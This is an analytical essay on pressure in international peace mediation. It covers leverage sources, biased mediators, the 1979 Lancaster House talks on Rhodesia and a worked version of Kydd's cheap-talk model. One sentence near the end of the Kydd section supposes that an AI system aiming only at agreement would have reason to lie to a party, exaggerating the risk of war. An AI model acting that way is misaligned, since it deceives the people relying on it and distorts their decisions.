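# Pressure on the weaker side in international peace mediation

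## Mediation, leverage and what counts as the weaker side

In international mediation, an outside party helps the opponents in a war, between states or within one, reach an agreement. The mediator may be a great power, a small state, an organisation such as the United Nations or a private person. Besides carrying messages, many mediators threaten to withdraw support, promise aid and set deadlines. Critics charge that this pressure falls on the side that is weaker or more dependent on the mediator, because that side is easier to influence.

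The weaker side in a conflict is often not the side that depends most on the mediator. A rebel army that is losing its war may not depend on the mediator at all, while a regional power may rely on the mediator for ammunition even when it is winning.

### Mediation, arbitration and force

In mediation, the disputants accept the mediator but stay free to refuse the mediator's proposals. In arbitration, they commit beforehand to a verdict that the arbitrator reaches by judicial procedure. The political scientists Zartman and Touval (1985) make this distinction in *International Mediation*, a study of eight cases. They also distinguish mediation from armed intervention, since a mediator does not rely on the direct use of force or set out to help one side win.

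In practice, mediation is hard to separate from force. Beardsley (2013), in *Using the Right Tool for the Job*, counts the American diplomat Richard Holbrooke as a mediator of the 1995 Dayton agreement on Bosnia, although Holbrooke worked while NATO was bombing Serb positions. An analyst can classify the bombing as force and the talks as mediation, but a government at the table weighs them together. A government is also free to refuse a mediator who supplies its weapons, but it may lose that supply if it does.

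Bercovitch and Lee, who studied mediation attempts between 1945 and 1995, likewise treat mediation as voluntary and non-binding, but they add that the third party must be impartial. That condition is hard to reconcile with their data, which have a category for mediators from the same bloc as one of the disputants. Impartiality is better treated as something a mediator may have or lack, because requiring it would exclude most of the mediators whom critics accuse of pressuring the weaker side.

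### Three roles

Zartman and Touval describe three roles for mediators. One is the communicator, who carries messages between parties who dare not meet, finds tactful wording, and may hold a concession that one side cannot give directly to the other. Algeria came close to this role in the 1980 and 1981 talks over the American hostages in Iran. Washington accepted the Algerians because they could reach people close to Ayatollah Khomeini.

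A formulator suggests ideas for a settlement. Parties deep in a conflict have committed themselves to positions and often cannot think of a settlement that would meet both sides' needs. Lord Carrington, the British foreign secretary, acted as a formulator in the 1979 talks on Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. He suggested that one agreement could contain both the constitution that the white Rhodesian Front demanded and the free election that the African Patriotic Front demanded.

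A manipulator uses its own rewards and punishments to change what the parties stand to gain or lose. Researchers also call this directive mediation or power mediation. In 1975, after talks on a second Israeli withdrawal in the Sinai had broken down, the United States announced a "reassessment" of its Middle East policy. It delayed deliveries of military material to Israel, put off Israeli requests for new economic and military aid, and discussed moving the matter to a conference in Geneva. One person can take several of these mediator roles. In the talks where he was the formulator, Carrington also threatened to use British influence in favor of one side.

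### Where leverage comes from

Leverage is a mediator's means of influencing a party, whether by persuasion, promises, threats or a shift of support. Scholars use the term loosely. Beardsley counts only positive and negative inducements. Landwehr (2019), in *The Impact and Diversity of Mediation Leverage*, a review of the research, repeats an older complaint that few scholars define the word and most take it to mean the ability to put pressure on the parties. The wider definition given first is more useful here, because a mediator with no money or army still has some means of influencing the parties.

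In 1985 Zartman and Touval traced leverage to three sources: the parties' need for a solution, their sensitivity to shifts of weight, and their interest in side payments. All three lie with the parties, so a mediator's leverage is limited by what the parties want and fear.

A party's need matters most in these cases, but it is unstable because it depends on how the party sees its own situation. A mediator can increase that need but cannot create it.

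Shifting weight means favouring one side, or threatening to, for example with arms deliveries or votes at the United Nations. During the Security Council debate on the war between India and Pakistan, Moscow threatened to shift its weight away from India. The mediator need not favour the stronger side. Zartman and Touval hold that a mediator needs a stalemate painful enough to make both sides look for a way out, and may have to support the losing side to maintain it.

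Side payments are benefits that the mediator adds to the deal or withholds. Henry Kissinger, as US secretary of state, offered economic aid to Rhodesia's white settlers. The Organization of American States and the Inter-American Development Bank told quarrelling Latin American governments that they would get no development money until they settled their disputes.

Touval and Zartman later lengthened the list to five sources, which *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation* (Zartman, 2008) names without defining. Another overview by Zartman, *Development of the Concepts of Negotiation and Mediation and Their Mechanisms*, describes four sources that seem to match four of the five names. It leaves out termination, but the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin gave a clear example of it when he mediated between India and Pakistan at Tashkent in 1966. The match with the 1985 list is approximate.

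| Source of leverage | What the mediator does | Nearest source in the 1985 list | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Portrays a settlement as better than continued conflict | Need for a solution | American mediators stressed to Britain and Argentina the cost of leaving the Falklands dispute in stalemate |
| Extraction | Obtains an attractive offer from the other side | Need for a solution | Washington induced Israel to withdraw from land in the Sinai and the Golan |
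| Termination | Threatens to stop mediating | Need for a solution | Kosygin threatened to call off the Tashkent talks |
| Deprivation | Withholds resources from one side or shifts them to the other | Shifting weight; side payments held back | Washington delayed military deliveries to Israel in 1975 |
| Gratification | Adds resources of its own to the outcome | Side payments | Washington renewed military supplies to Argentina |

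Extraction involves a concession by one side that benefits the other. Through American mediation in the 1970s, Egypt gained land that Israel gave up, so an account that looks only at the receiving side will miss the pressure on the side making the concession. Termination, the threat to walk out, applies to all parties but puts more pressure on the one with more to lose from a breakdown. A mediator can therefore say the same thing to both sides and still move mainly the weaker one.

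### Weaker, more dependent, more willing

The weaker party in a negotiation is the one with the worse fallback, meaning what it expects to get if the talks fail. The fallback depends partly on how many soldiers a party has, but also on everything else it can count on without a deal. In the United Nations talks on Cyprus, the mediators wanted the Greek Cypriots to agree to a settlement with the Turkish side. The European Union had already promised the Greek Cypriots membership without making it conditional on a settlement. Zartman concludes that this gave them an alternative at least as good as the plan on offer, and that the mediators lost their leverage as a result. He also thinks the Greek Cypriots misjudged, because the plan would have left 5,000 Turkish troops on the island for a limited time, while refusal left 25,000 there indefinitely. But a party's bargaining strength depends on what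 it expects, even when it is mistaken.

The dependent party is the one that needs the mediator's aid, arms or recognition more than its opponent does. This matters, according to Zartman and Touval, because a mediator can press a party harder when it has more ties to suspend and more goods the party values to withhold. But they add that a mediator who suspends ties loses a channel of influence, and that the party may resent the treatment, decide to do without the goods, or throw the mediator out.

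The weaker party in a war may not be the one a mediator presses, as an invented example shows. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each of them. If the war goes on, state A expects the equivalent of 70 and state B, the weaker party, expects 45. These expectations add up to 115, so no division of the territory is better than war for both. Now suppose A depends on the mediator for ammunition, and a threat to stop deliveries lowers A's expectation to 50. If B does not raise its own expectation in response, any division that gives A between 50 and 55 leaves neither side worse off than war would. Negotiation theorists call such a range the zone of possible agreement. The mediator has pressed A, which is still the stronger party by 50 to 45. The mediator could also have closed the gap without pressing either side, by adding a little more than 15 in outside money to the deal.

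In the Sinai talks of 1975, Israel had the better fallback because it would keep the land if the talks failed, while Egypt would go without it. But Israel also relied on the United States for arms and aid, and the United States used that dependence as leverage.

A party can be weak without being willing to concede. Zartman (2008), in *Negotiation and Conflict Management*, finds that weaker parties do best when they borrow power from the setting, the procedure, a third party or even the opponent. Weakness at home can also make a concession impossible. In the 1980s the United States tried to get South Africa to agree on Namibia by arranging for Cuban troops to leave neighbouring Angola. According to Zartman and Touval, the effort stalled for a long time because the Angolan government was too weak internally to concede this. They argue that agreement comes most easily when each party sees its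 preferred solution blocked but is strong enough to defend a compromise against its own opposition. A strong party may be eager to settle because it is losing more in the war than the land is worth.

So a concession by the weaker side does not by itself show that anyone exploited its weakness, nor does a refusal show that it was strong.

### Past ties and slanted proposals

A biased mediator prefers the same outcomes as one party or has closer ties to that party. Zartman adopts the distinction between source bias and content bias that Kristine Höglund and Isak Svensson drew in their work on Norway's mediation in Sri Lanka. Source bias comes from the mediator's past ties, while content bias is found in the mediator's present conduct, above all in proposals that give one side more than a balanced share.

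The terms agreed at Tashkent were fairly even, although the mediator was closer to India. The Soviet Union had long supported India, but Pakistan accepted it as mediator, partly because a friend of India looked able to bring India into an agreement. Scholars call this delivering a party, which means getting the side closer to the mediator to make the concessions that a deal needs. Both sides agreed to withdraw their forces to the prewar lines, and neither strengthened its claim to Kashmir.

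In Rhodesia, the mediators' ties and the content of the settlement they sought favored different sides. African nationalists suspected Britain and the United States of sympathy with the white settlers. Yet the American government would support only an outcome that opened the way to majority rule, the core of the African position.

Mediators do not always keep ties and content separate. Zartman argues that a mediator with close ties to one side must usually give that side something new to persuade it to move, as Washington did when it assured Israel of arms while inducing it to withdraw. Scholars dispute whether such bias helps or harms, and game theorists, including Andrew Kydd, have modelled it formally. Either way, a record of friendship with one side does not prove that the mediator pressed the other.

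### Signs that a mediator pressed one side

Parties sign bad deals for many reasons, such as a lost battle, so the terms alone are weak evidence that a mediator pressed one of them. Showing pressure requires evidence that the mediator made a threat or promise to the party, that the party then made a concession, and that the mediator made no equal demand of the other side. Promises count because a dependent party that is offered aid knows it will go without that aid if it refuses.

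The Rhodesian talks only partly fit this. Britain threatened to shift its support to the "internal settlement", which excluded the Patriotic Front, and the Patriotic Front then accepted a constitution with guarantees for the white minority. But the whites had to give up their rule, which was at least as heavy a demand. The evidence is stronger in the Sinai case. The United States withheld arms and aid from Israel, which agreed that September to withdraw further, and Zartman and Touval record no comparable measure against Egypt. Besides putting pressure on Israel, the United States also compensated it.

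Each part of the test can mislead. A party that concedes after a threat may have been going to concede anyway. The parties' own testimony is also doubtful. Landwehr notes that leaders accept mediators partly to have someone to blame. A minister who must defend an unpopular concession at home also has an incentive to describe the pressure as irresistible. It is even harder to judge whether the demands on each side are equal. A ceasefire along the current front requires both armies to stop shooting, but it leaves the occupier with the territory it has taken.

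A list of signed agreements also leaves out cases where a party defied the mediator's threat and made no concession. These cases are good evidence of whom the mediator chose to press, so a fair test of the charge that mediators press the weaker side has to count them.

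## The case for mediators with leverage

Governments at war often accept a mediator that has its own interests and the means to hurt them. Defenders of power mediation point to what the parties hope to gain. Zartman and Touval argue that a party accepts a mediator because it expects the mediator to produce a better outcome than more fighting would, or better terms than it could get by talking directly to its enemy. It may also accept because refusing would damage its relations with the would-be mediator. On this view, even a scrupulously fair outsider has little to offer if it cannot influence the other side.

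Some mediators want to stop a war that threatens their alliances, and others want influence with one or both parties. Zartman and Touval do not treat these motives as a defect. They doubt that humanitarian feeling alone explains why governments spend money and prestige on mediation.

### Keeping a stalemate alive

A side that expects to win has little reason to settle, so talks need a stalemate that hurts both sides. A powerful mediator becomes a third party to the contest, and each side tries to draw it into a coalition against the other. According to Zartman and Touval, the mediator should resist this and keep the two sides deadlocked, so that both look to it for a way out. The mediator's bargaining power comes from the constant possibility that it will join one side if the talks fail.

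A mediator can preserve a deadlock by giving the losing side material support or endorsing some of its demands. Zartman and Touval defend this by arguing that a defeated party may try to overturn the result at the first chance, and may have interests that a fair settlement should respect. They also admit that a mediator may not want that party defeated, or may want to keep its own role in the region.

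An invented example shows how this could protect the weaker party. Suppose two sides dispute territory worth 100 to each. If the war goes on, the stronger side expects 80 and the weaker side 10, so both gain only from a deal that gives the weaker side between 10 and 20. Now suppose the mediator arms the weaker side, so that the stronger side expects only 50 from more fighting and the weaker side 30. Deals that benefit both now give the weaker side between 30 and 50, and even the worst of these is better for it than the best deal possible before.

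Too much help would undermine the talks. If the arms raised the weaker side's expectation to 55, the two expectations would add up to 105, and no division could leave both sides better off than war. Zartman and Touval therefore say that the support must be conditional and that the mediator should use it to win the weaker side's commitment to a mediated agreement.

The last step in the argument is that each party welcomes a mediator's leverage over its opponent but protests when the mediator pressures that party too. This is another reason to distrust a party's complaints about pressure. In the Rhodesian talks, both sides claimed that the mediators favoured their adversary. A weak party has much to gain from a mediator with leverage, because it cannot move its opponent alone.

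This protection lasts only as long as the mediator wants the weaker side to hold out. A mediator who wanted only a quick signature could leave the first balance in the example unchanged and press the weaker side to accept 12.

### Lancaster House, 1979

The talks that ended white rule in Rhodesia are a good test because the British mediator threatened one side openly and later talked about it. The white minority had illegally declared independence from Britain in 1965. Two guerrilla movements, Joshua Nkomo's ZAPU and Robert Mugabe's ZANU, fought the white government together as the Patriotic Front, with bases in Zambia and Mozambique. In April 1979 the white leader, Ian Smith, staged an election without them that made Bishop Abel Muzorewa the first black prime minister, although whites kept most of the real influence.

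An earlier conference in Geneva in 1976 had failed. At a 2005 seminar of former participants, published in the Institute of Contemporary British History's *Britain and Rhodesia* (2008), the diplomat Robin Byatt recalled that only the British delegation had thought a settlement was in its interest. By 1979 the war was hurting more people. Sanctions were having an effect, and whites were leaving. Byatt said the army could still raid villages but could no longer govern much beyond the central plateau. Some guerrillas were also tired of fighting. Lord Carrington, the British mediator, remembered that only Mugabe did not want a settlement, because he expected to win without one.

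#### The threat to the Patriotic Front

Margaret Thatcher, the new British prime minister, at first favoured a deal with Smith and Muzorewa, according to FCO Historians' *The Lancaster House Agreement forty years on* (2019). Carrington thought this would isolate Britain, since almost no government except South Africa's would recognise Muzorewa. At a Commonwealth meeting in Lusaka in August 1979, Britain agreed to hold a conference with all parties, which opened on 10 September. The official report, *Southern Rhodesia Constitutional Conference Held at Lancaster House, London*, gives the conference's purpose as agreeing an "Independence Constitution" and elections under British authority.

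Carrington took the constitution first, then the transition, then the ceasefire, and would not start a subject until the parties had settled the previous one. The draft constitution of 3 October reserved a fifth of the seats in the lower house for whites, who were about 3 percent of the population, for seven years. It also guaranteed civil servants' pensions and compensation for white farmers whose land the state took. Muzorewa's delegation accepted the draft before the Patriotic Front did.

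This order of events made Carrington's threat possible. According to *The Big Gamble*, a history based on diplomatic archives (Scarnecchia 2023), he told the Patriotic Front in October that Britain would go on with Muzorewa alone unless the Front accepted the constitution, including compensation for farmers. Carrington then met Muzorewa without the Patriotic Front. Mugabe told the American ambassador that these meetings had wrecked his side's confidence in Carrington. The Patriotic Front accepted the constitution within days.

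Carrington later told the Institute of Contemporary British History seminar that the fear that Britain would recognise Muzorewa if the conference failed was always in Nkomo's and Mugabe's minds "because we put it there". He said he had had no other leverage over them.

Historians differ on whether Carrington would have done it. White, in *The Lancaster House Conference of 1979*, finds that he assured Washington on 10 October that he would not make a separate deal, and that he knew from diplomatic cables how hard it would be for the Patriotic Front to leave. Scarnecchia thinks Carrington was quite willing to see the talks collapse, as long as Mugabe got the blame. The two accounts are compatible if Carrington hoped for agreement but had prepared for failure. The Patriotic Front believed he would do it, and that was what mattered in the talks. Mozambique's Joaquim Chissano told a British diplomat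 that the Front's leaders feared Muzorewa could now put the constitution into effect and win recognition.

#### The front-line states

The neighbouring African states that backed the guerrillas, known as the front-line states, had more leverage over the Patriotic Front than Britain did. Days before the conference, at a summit in Havana, President Samora Machel of Mozambique told Nkomo and Mugabe to go and negotiate. White reports that Machel also said his government would support whoever won the elections. During the October deadlock, Josiah Tongogara, Mugabe's military commander, brought a message from Mozambique that the movements would lose their bases if they walked out.

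These governments were suffering from the war. Rhodesian forces raided Zambia and Mozambique, and Machel could not get the food he wanted from Rhodesia. President Julius Nyerere of Tanzania was furious at Carrington's ultimatums but kept urging a conclusion to the talks. He advised the Patriotic Front to settle and deal with land once it was in government, according to SARDC's *21 December 1979*, an account by a southern African research centre. British and American officials offered help with land in general terms, but neither government committed to a sum.

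Zambia's president, Kenneth Kaunda, helped to settle the dispute over the transition. The Patriotic Front wanted six months to bring refugees home and campaign. Kaunda proposed at least four months and a large force of Commonwealth observers. Carrington had first planned for elections four to six weeks after the ceasefire, and he extended this only to eight or nine weeks. The Patriotic Front signed anyway. White concludes that the front-line presidents shaped the settlement as much as anyone, which fits the evidence better than crediting Carrington's skill alone.

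The front-line states helped Britain, but the diplomat Derek Day recalled that their representatives in London also encouraged the Patriotic Front to press the British as hard as it could. Vuković (2016), in *International Multiparty Mediation and Conflict Management*, notes that several mediators can pool their resources but may also send mixed signals. At Lancaster House, Carrington kept the front-line states and the Americans out of the conference, and only Britain spoke as mediator, while the front-line states supplied much of the leverage from outside.

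#### The demands on Salisbury

Britain also pressed Muzorewa's side, mostly by withholding recognition and sanctions relief. Before the conference, Day spent weeks in Salisbury explaining that without further constitutional change, Britain was unlikely to recognise the new government and sanctions would stay. On 22 October Carrington proposed that a British governor take direct control until the elections. According to Hubbard, Muzorewa stalled because he hoped the Patriotic Front would walk out and leave Britain to settle with him alone. He gave way on 28 October, according to FCDO Historians' *Lancaster House 1979*.

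| | Patriotic Front | Salisbury delegation |
|---|---|---|
| British pressure | Threat to settle with Muzorewa alone and recognise his government | No recognition and no end to sanctions without a wider settlement |
| Pressure from its backers | Loss of bases if it walked out | South Africa kept paying for the war and hoped the Patriotic Front would leave the talks |
| Main concessions | Reserved white seats, pensions, compensation for land, a short transition under the existing police | Muzorewa's control of the government, and new elections open to the guerrilla movements |
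| Main gains | Legal status and a chance to win power by election | An end to sanctions and guarantees for the white minority |

Scarnecchia quotes South African notes from August 1979 that show officials hoping Mugabe and Nkomo would wreck the conference so that sanctions on Muzorewa's government would end. Carrington, however, remembered Pretoria as wanting a settlement because supporting Rhodesia cost so much. The front-line states threatened to abandon their own clients, but these accounts record no comparable threat from Pretoria.

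#### Which side Britain pressed harder

British policy was that the talks would go on without any delegation that left. The rule applied to both sides but was a greater threat to the Patriotic Front. If the Patriotic Front left, Britain could settle with Muzorewa's government, which already ran the country's army and civil service. Britain had no such option if Muzorewa left, so in the conference itself Carrington pressed the Patriotic Front harder. The British diplomat Brian Barder recalled complaining weekly to his colleague Robin Renwick that he was too rough with the Africans.

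But Britain pressed both sides. The Salisbury delegation gave up its government, and the Patriotic Front dropped terms it had hoped to impose.

Whether Britain pressed the weaker side depends on how one judges the guerrillas' chances of winning the war. Carrington thought they would win. The historian Terence Ranger, who chaired much of the 2005 seminar, thought they could never win militarily. If Carrington was right, he used his hardest threat against the side with the better prospects, and the protection went to a white minority that was losing. This is close to what Zartman and Touval recommend. But the guerrillas' prospects depended on bases in other countries. Once Mozambique threatened to close them, the Patriotic Front's alternative to a settlement was far worse than its position on the battlefield suggested. Its dependence on its allies made it weak, and the mediator could use that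 weakness though he had not created it.

Leverage may also explain less of the agreement than this account suggests. Ranger suggested that the conference succeeded because every party thought it would win the election, and Carrington agreed that they had all deluded themselves. Parties that each expect to win a vote can sign the same document without anyone forcing them. But optimism does not explain the timing, since the Patriotic Front held out over the constitution until Carrington set a deadline.

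Britain's power over the Patriotic Front continued after the signing, when guerrillas assembled in camps under the authority of the governor, Lord Soames. Robert Jackson, who worked with Soames, said that senior officials wanted to suspend voting in districts that Mugabe's party was likely to win, citing intimidation. Soames refused, and Mugabe won by a wide margin, which surprised most of the negotiators.

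### The limits its defenders admit

Zartman and Touval think the parties' own need for a way out matters more than the mediator's leverage, so they claim less for leverage than their critics sometimes suppose. In all eight of their cases, the mediators had staked their reputations on success while the parties were unwilling to give up their conflict. It is hard for a mediator to threaten the parties with failure when the mediator fears it more than they do.

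Rewards and punishments also stop giving the mediator leverage once they have worked, because it has then handed over the reward or has to lift the punishment. A mediator cannot safely promise one party more than the other will deliver, so its leverage over each side limits its leverage over the other.

Punishment can also backfire by causing resentment or cutting off contact. In the talks on Namibia, the Carter administration used only verbal sanctions against South Africa, and even these proved counterproductive. The ultimatums at Lancaster House left distrust that the British later had to overcome. Jackson remembered Mugabe's relations with the governor's staff as frigid until the governor, Soames, invited Mugabe to talk alone.

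These limits protect a party less if it depends on the mediator's aid. A party that doesn't need the aid can respond to a threat by leaving, but a dependent party may have to comply even if it resents the threat just as much.

Beardsley adds that pressure gives the parties artificial reasons to agree, which fade after the signing when the mediator turns to other matters. His starkest example is Rwanda. Outside governments pushed hard for the Arusha Accords of 1993 and promised a peacekeeping force, but the force arrived late and was weaker than expected. Hutu extremists whom the peace process had left out took advantage of this, and the Tutsi and moderate Hutu, whom the agreement should have protected, were exposed to the genocide of 1994. The case could also be read as a failure to keep up the pressure, and no single cause explains a genocide.

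Too little leverage can be as dangerous for the weaker side as too much. When Kofi Annan tried to arrange a ceasefire in Syria, Russia and China blocked any Security Council threat of punishment, and Bashar al-Assad's forces kept attacking rebel positions. Beardsley therefore recommends heavy leverage mainly for stopping mass killing that is under way or imminent. For a lasting peace he prefers less leverage, as in the Indonesian province of Aceh, where the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari helped to formulate a settlement although he had no means of rewarding or punishing the parties. But the 2004 tsunami and Indonesian military gains had already given them reasons to talk.

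### Why so many mediators are weak

Many mediators have no leverage, which is odd if parties accept mediators for their leverage. Beardsley's *Intervention without leverage* (2009) offers two explanations. Powerful states may prefer to leave a conflict to someone else, or a party may want a weak mediator because it distrusts its opponent. The opponent can use talks to gain time, perhaps to rearm, and a party can try such talks and walk out more easily under a weak mediator than under a powerful one.

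Beardsley tested both ideas on data about conflicts within states, using models that treat the arrival of a weak mediator and of a strong one as competing possibilities. Weak mediators were more likely where a party had strong incentives to stall because fighting was costly in the short run, leaders faced domestic pressure without democratic accountability, or bargaining power was shifting. They were less likely where foreign investment was substantial or strong states were nearby, which fits the idea that supply matters too. The models cannot show what a party's leaders intended, because Beardsley inferred the motive to stall from the party's circumstances. Beardsley therefore also examined the 2002 ceasefire in Sri Lanka, which Norway brokered.

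The finding qualifies the claim that parties want mediators to use leverage on their opponents. They want this when they expect the opponent to bargain seriously, but otherwise they may forgo the mediator's help in pressuring the opponent so that they stay free to leave the talks themselves.

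## The case for mediators who favour one side

Mediators in labour disputes have long treated impartiality as a condition of their work, and early writers on international mediation adopted the rule. The political scientist Saadia Touval departed from it in 1975. Zartman, who often wrote with Touval, traces the change to the Middle East, where President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had just taken a chance on Kissinger as a mediator. Sadat wanted land that Israel held, and the United States, as Israel's friend, was well placed to get it for him.

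### Delivering a friend

Touval argues that a mediator's bias is useful when the mediator can get concessions from the side it favours, because these bring the other side closer to an agreement. The other side tolerates the bias for the sake of those concessions. If the mediator cannot obtain them, the other side has let its enemy's ally into the talks without gaining anything in return.

When a mediator favours the stronger side, the argument for biased mediators contradicts the critics of mediation. The mediator has most influence over the side it favours, so the pressure falls on the stronger side and the weaker side gains. The Sinai talks of 1975 fit this argument, although whether Washington secured concessions from Israel at Camp David is a separate question.

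The party a mediator favours need not be the stronger one. In 1979 the front-line states helped secure the Patriotic Front's agreement by threatening to close its bases. The Patriotic Front needed those bases, just as Israel needed American arms. Both came under pressure from a patron they depended on, but only Israel clearly had a better fallback than its opponent. Touval and the critics therefore both expect a mediator to press a party that depends on it. They disagree about whether that party is usually the weaker one.

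The United Nations talks on Cyprus show how biased mediators can fail to deliver the side they favour. Turkey regarded the European Union, and to a lesser degree the UN, as biased towards the Greek Cypriots, and so expected them to secure Greek Cypriot agreement to terms that Turkey could accept. The UN mediators produced such terms. But the EU had already promised membership, so it had no inducements left to offer, and Greece could veto any EU pressure. The UN team had assumed that Turkey was the obstacle and paid little attention to winning over the Greek Cypriots. In Zartman's view, the failure only confirmed the bias Turkey had seen from the start.

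Zartman also contrasts two mediators between Britain and Argentina after the Falklands War. Switzerland was neutral and made no progress. Argentina's new democratic government then turned to the United States, which had sided with Britain, because Washington could get the British to negotiate. This led to an agreement that Zartman calls important but symbolic. The comparison is weak evidence that bias helps a mediator, because the United States also had far more to offer than Switzerland.

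### The Falklands and Kosovo warnings

Mediators usually need arms, aid or some other reward to deliver an agreement. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) makes a case for biased mediators that can only pass on information. He begins with one warning that failed and one that worked.

In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to persuade the Argentine generals to withdraw. He sent an envoy to tell their leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, privately that Britain would fight if the talks failed and that the United States would support it. The warning was true, but Argentina ignored it. According to Haig's memoirs, Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight."

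In June 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia over its treatment of the Kosovo Albanians, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks with the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic. Milosevic accepted NATO's latest proposals. A Russian source later said the Russians had told him to take the threat of a ground attack seriously.

Kydd explains the difference by what each mediator wanted. Haig admitted that he sympathised with the British. He would have had reason to predict a British attack even if he had thought one unlikely, since the prediction might persuade Argentina to leave the islands. Russia sympathised with Serbia and had no such reason to exaggerate the danger, so Milosevic could take its warning as sincere.

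Both cases allow other explanations. NATO had been bombing for more than two months when Milosevic gave way. Kydd himself cites Andrew Stigler's counterargument that Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims and that the threat of invasion did not matter much. Haig's message gave information, but it was also a threat, because it promised American support for Britain. Galtieri may simply have been sure that he was right.

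The Kosovo case also shows that a mediator friendly to the weaker side does not always protect it. Serbia was far weaker than NATO, and in Kydd's reading, Russia's friendship with Serbia made it easier for NATO to get its terms.

### Kydd's model

Kydd treats the mediator's warning as cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and that change the outcome only if the listener believes them. A government that threatens war has an incentive to bluff, including when it talks to a mediator, so a mediator that only repeated such threats would add nothing. Kydd assumes that the mediator has some information of its own, for example from intelligence services.

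Two players divide something worth 1. Player 1 already holds a share *s* and would rather keep it than fight, so Kydd calls this player satisfied. Argentina was in this position once it had the islands. Whether player 2 prefers war to the status quo depends on its cost of fighting, *c*₂, which only player 2 knows. Player 1 knows only that *c*₂ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *k*.

The mediator first receives a signal, which is sometimes wrong, of whether player 2's cost of war is high or low. Player 2 would fight over the status quo only if its cost is low. The mediator then reports the signal to player 1, truthfully or not. Player 1 proposes to keep a share *x* and leave the rest to player 2, who accepts or goes to war. If *p* is player 1's chance of winning, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the players' costs of war, then war is worth *p* − *c*₁ to player 1 and 1 − *p* − *c*₂ to player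 2. Player 2 therefore accepts any proposal in which *x* is at most *p* + *c*₂.

The mediator's payoff is γ*x* if the players agree and γ*p* − *c*ₘ if they fight. The term *c*ₘ measures how much the mediator wants to avoid war, and γ (gamma) measures its bias. The mediator wants player 1 to keep more if γ is positive and player 2 to get more if γ is negative. If γ is zero, it wants only an agreement, whatever the terms.

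#### Kydd's example in numbers

Kydd plots his results as curves, setting *p* at 0.4, *s* at 0.6, *k* at 0.4, the chance of a wrong signal at 0.4, and both *c*₁ and *c*ₘ at 0.3. The figures below are calculated from his formulas and do not appear in his article.

Before any signal, player 2 is equally likely to have high or low costs. A signal that costs are high lowers the chance that player 2 would fight over the status quo to 40 percent, and a signal that they are low raises it to 60 percent. If player 1 believes a report of high costs, its expected payoff from asking for *x* is 2*x* − 2*x*² − 0.08, which is largest at *x* = 0.5. If it believes a report of low costs, its best proposal falls to about 0.417, because player 2 is more likely to fight.

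| What the mediator has learned | What it tells player 1 | Share player 1 asks to keep | Risk of war | Mediator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 will probably not fight | The truth | 0.500 | 20% | 0.4800γ − 0.06 |
| Player 2 will probably not fight | That player 2 probably will | 0.417 | 3.3% | 0.4161γ − 0.01 |
| Player 2 will probably fight | The truth | 0.417 | 5% | 0.4158γ − 0.015 |
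| Player 2 will probably fight | That player 2 probably will not | 0.500 | 30% | 0.4700γ − 0.09 |

Warning player 1 that player 2 will probably fight would lower the risk of war if player 1 believed it, whatever the mediator has learned. A mediator that cares only about avoiding war (γ = 0) therefore always gives the warning. Player 1 can work this out, so it ignores the warning.

A mediator biased towards player 1 also dislikes seeing player 1 concede more than necessary. After a signal that player 2 will probably not fight, the mediator does better by being honest if 0.4800γ − 0.06 is greater than 0.4161γ − 0.01, which means γ must be above about 0.78. After the opposite signal, it does better by being honest if γ is below about 1.38. A mediator with a stronger bias than that would hide the danger, because it would want player 1 to take a harder line than player 1 would choose. With a γ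 of 1, the mediator has exactly player 1's preferences and tells the truth. Even then, the model has a second equilibrium in which the mediator sends random messages and player 1 ignores them.

The limits depend on how badly the mediator wants to avoid war. If *c*ₘ doubles to 0.6, both limits double, to about 1.57 and 2.77. A mediator with a γ of 1 would then lie to player 1, although it values the disputed share just as player 1 does, because war would be twice as bad for it. This matters for the critics' charge because a mediator that wants agreement badly enough can have a reason to frighten a party without favouring its opponent, and even while favouring that party. The same would be true of an AI system whose only aim was agreement.

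In the model, player 1 knows the mediator's preferences, so it does not believe the warning. But a government that misjudges the mediator, or has no other way of learning what its enemy intends, may believe such a warning. By the figures above, a mediator whose warnings player 1 always believed would cut the average risk of war to about 4 percent. However, player 1 would then keep only 0.417, even when the mediator knew that player 1 could probably have kept 0.5.

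#### Who gets the warning

The mediator tries to frighten the player who holds more than it could expect from fighting and does not know whether its opponent will attack. In Kydd's example, this is player 1, who is also the weaker party. Player 1 expects 0.1 from war, while player 2 expects at least 0.2.

But the result does not depend on player 1 being the weaker side. Suppose *p* is 0.7 and *s* is 0.9, with everything else unchanged. Player 1 now expects 0.4 from war and player 2 at most 0.3, so player 1 has the better fallback. The amounts player 1 gives up after each message, the risks of war and the limits on γ all stay the same, so the mediator has just as strong an incentive to exaggerate when the listener is the stronger side. Weakness could still matter in practice if a weaker government had poorer intelligence and could not check what the mediator told it.

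#### Whether honest advice prevents wars

In Kydd's own example, honest mediation does not reduce the average risk of conflict, although he writes that the model shows mediation making conflict less likely. The two signals are equally likely, so an honest mediator leaves an average risk of 12.5 percent, midway between 20 and 5. With no mediator, player 1 would ask for 0.45, and the risk would also be 12.5 percent. Honest advice makes player 1 firmer when player 2 will probably give way and more generous when it probably will not, and here the two effects cancel out. With other values of *k*, honest advice can raise or lower the average risk.

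In the example, the honest friend shifts the division in player 1's favour at player 2's expense. Player 1's expected payoff rises slightly, from 0.406 to 0.410, and player 2's falls from 0.553 to 0.547.

### Limits of the argument

Kydd's model covers only one mediation tactic, asking for a concession by warning that the other side will otherwise fight. Kydd acknowledges that the model leaves out proposals, threats and aid, and does not claim that this tactic matters more than the others. He also grants that his mediator looks rather like an adviser to one side, but replies that real mediators often give such advice.

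Only one side in the model is uncertain, since player 2 knows all it needs to know. In many wars each side doubts the other's resolve, and each would need a friendly mediator to tell it the truth. One mediator can hardly be biased towards both sides, except perhaps on different issues, but several mediators together could be. Menninga, in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (2023), argues that a group of mediators that includes friends of both sides has an advantage, although Menninga's reason is that it eases the parties' fears about whether the other will keep its commitments.

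A mediator who favours one side may also know too little about the other. Haig could judge British intentions well because he had worked with British officials for years, but that work had also made him sympathetic to them. Kydd concludes that good mediators are rare, because someone close enough to one side to be credible to it may have nothing new to tell it about the other.

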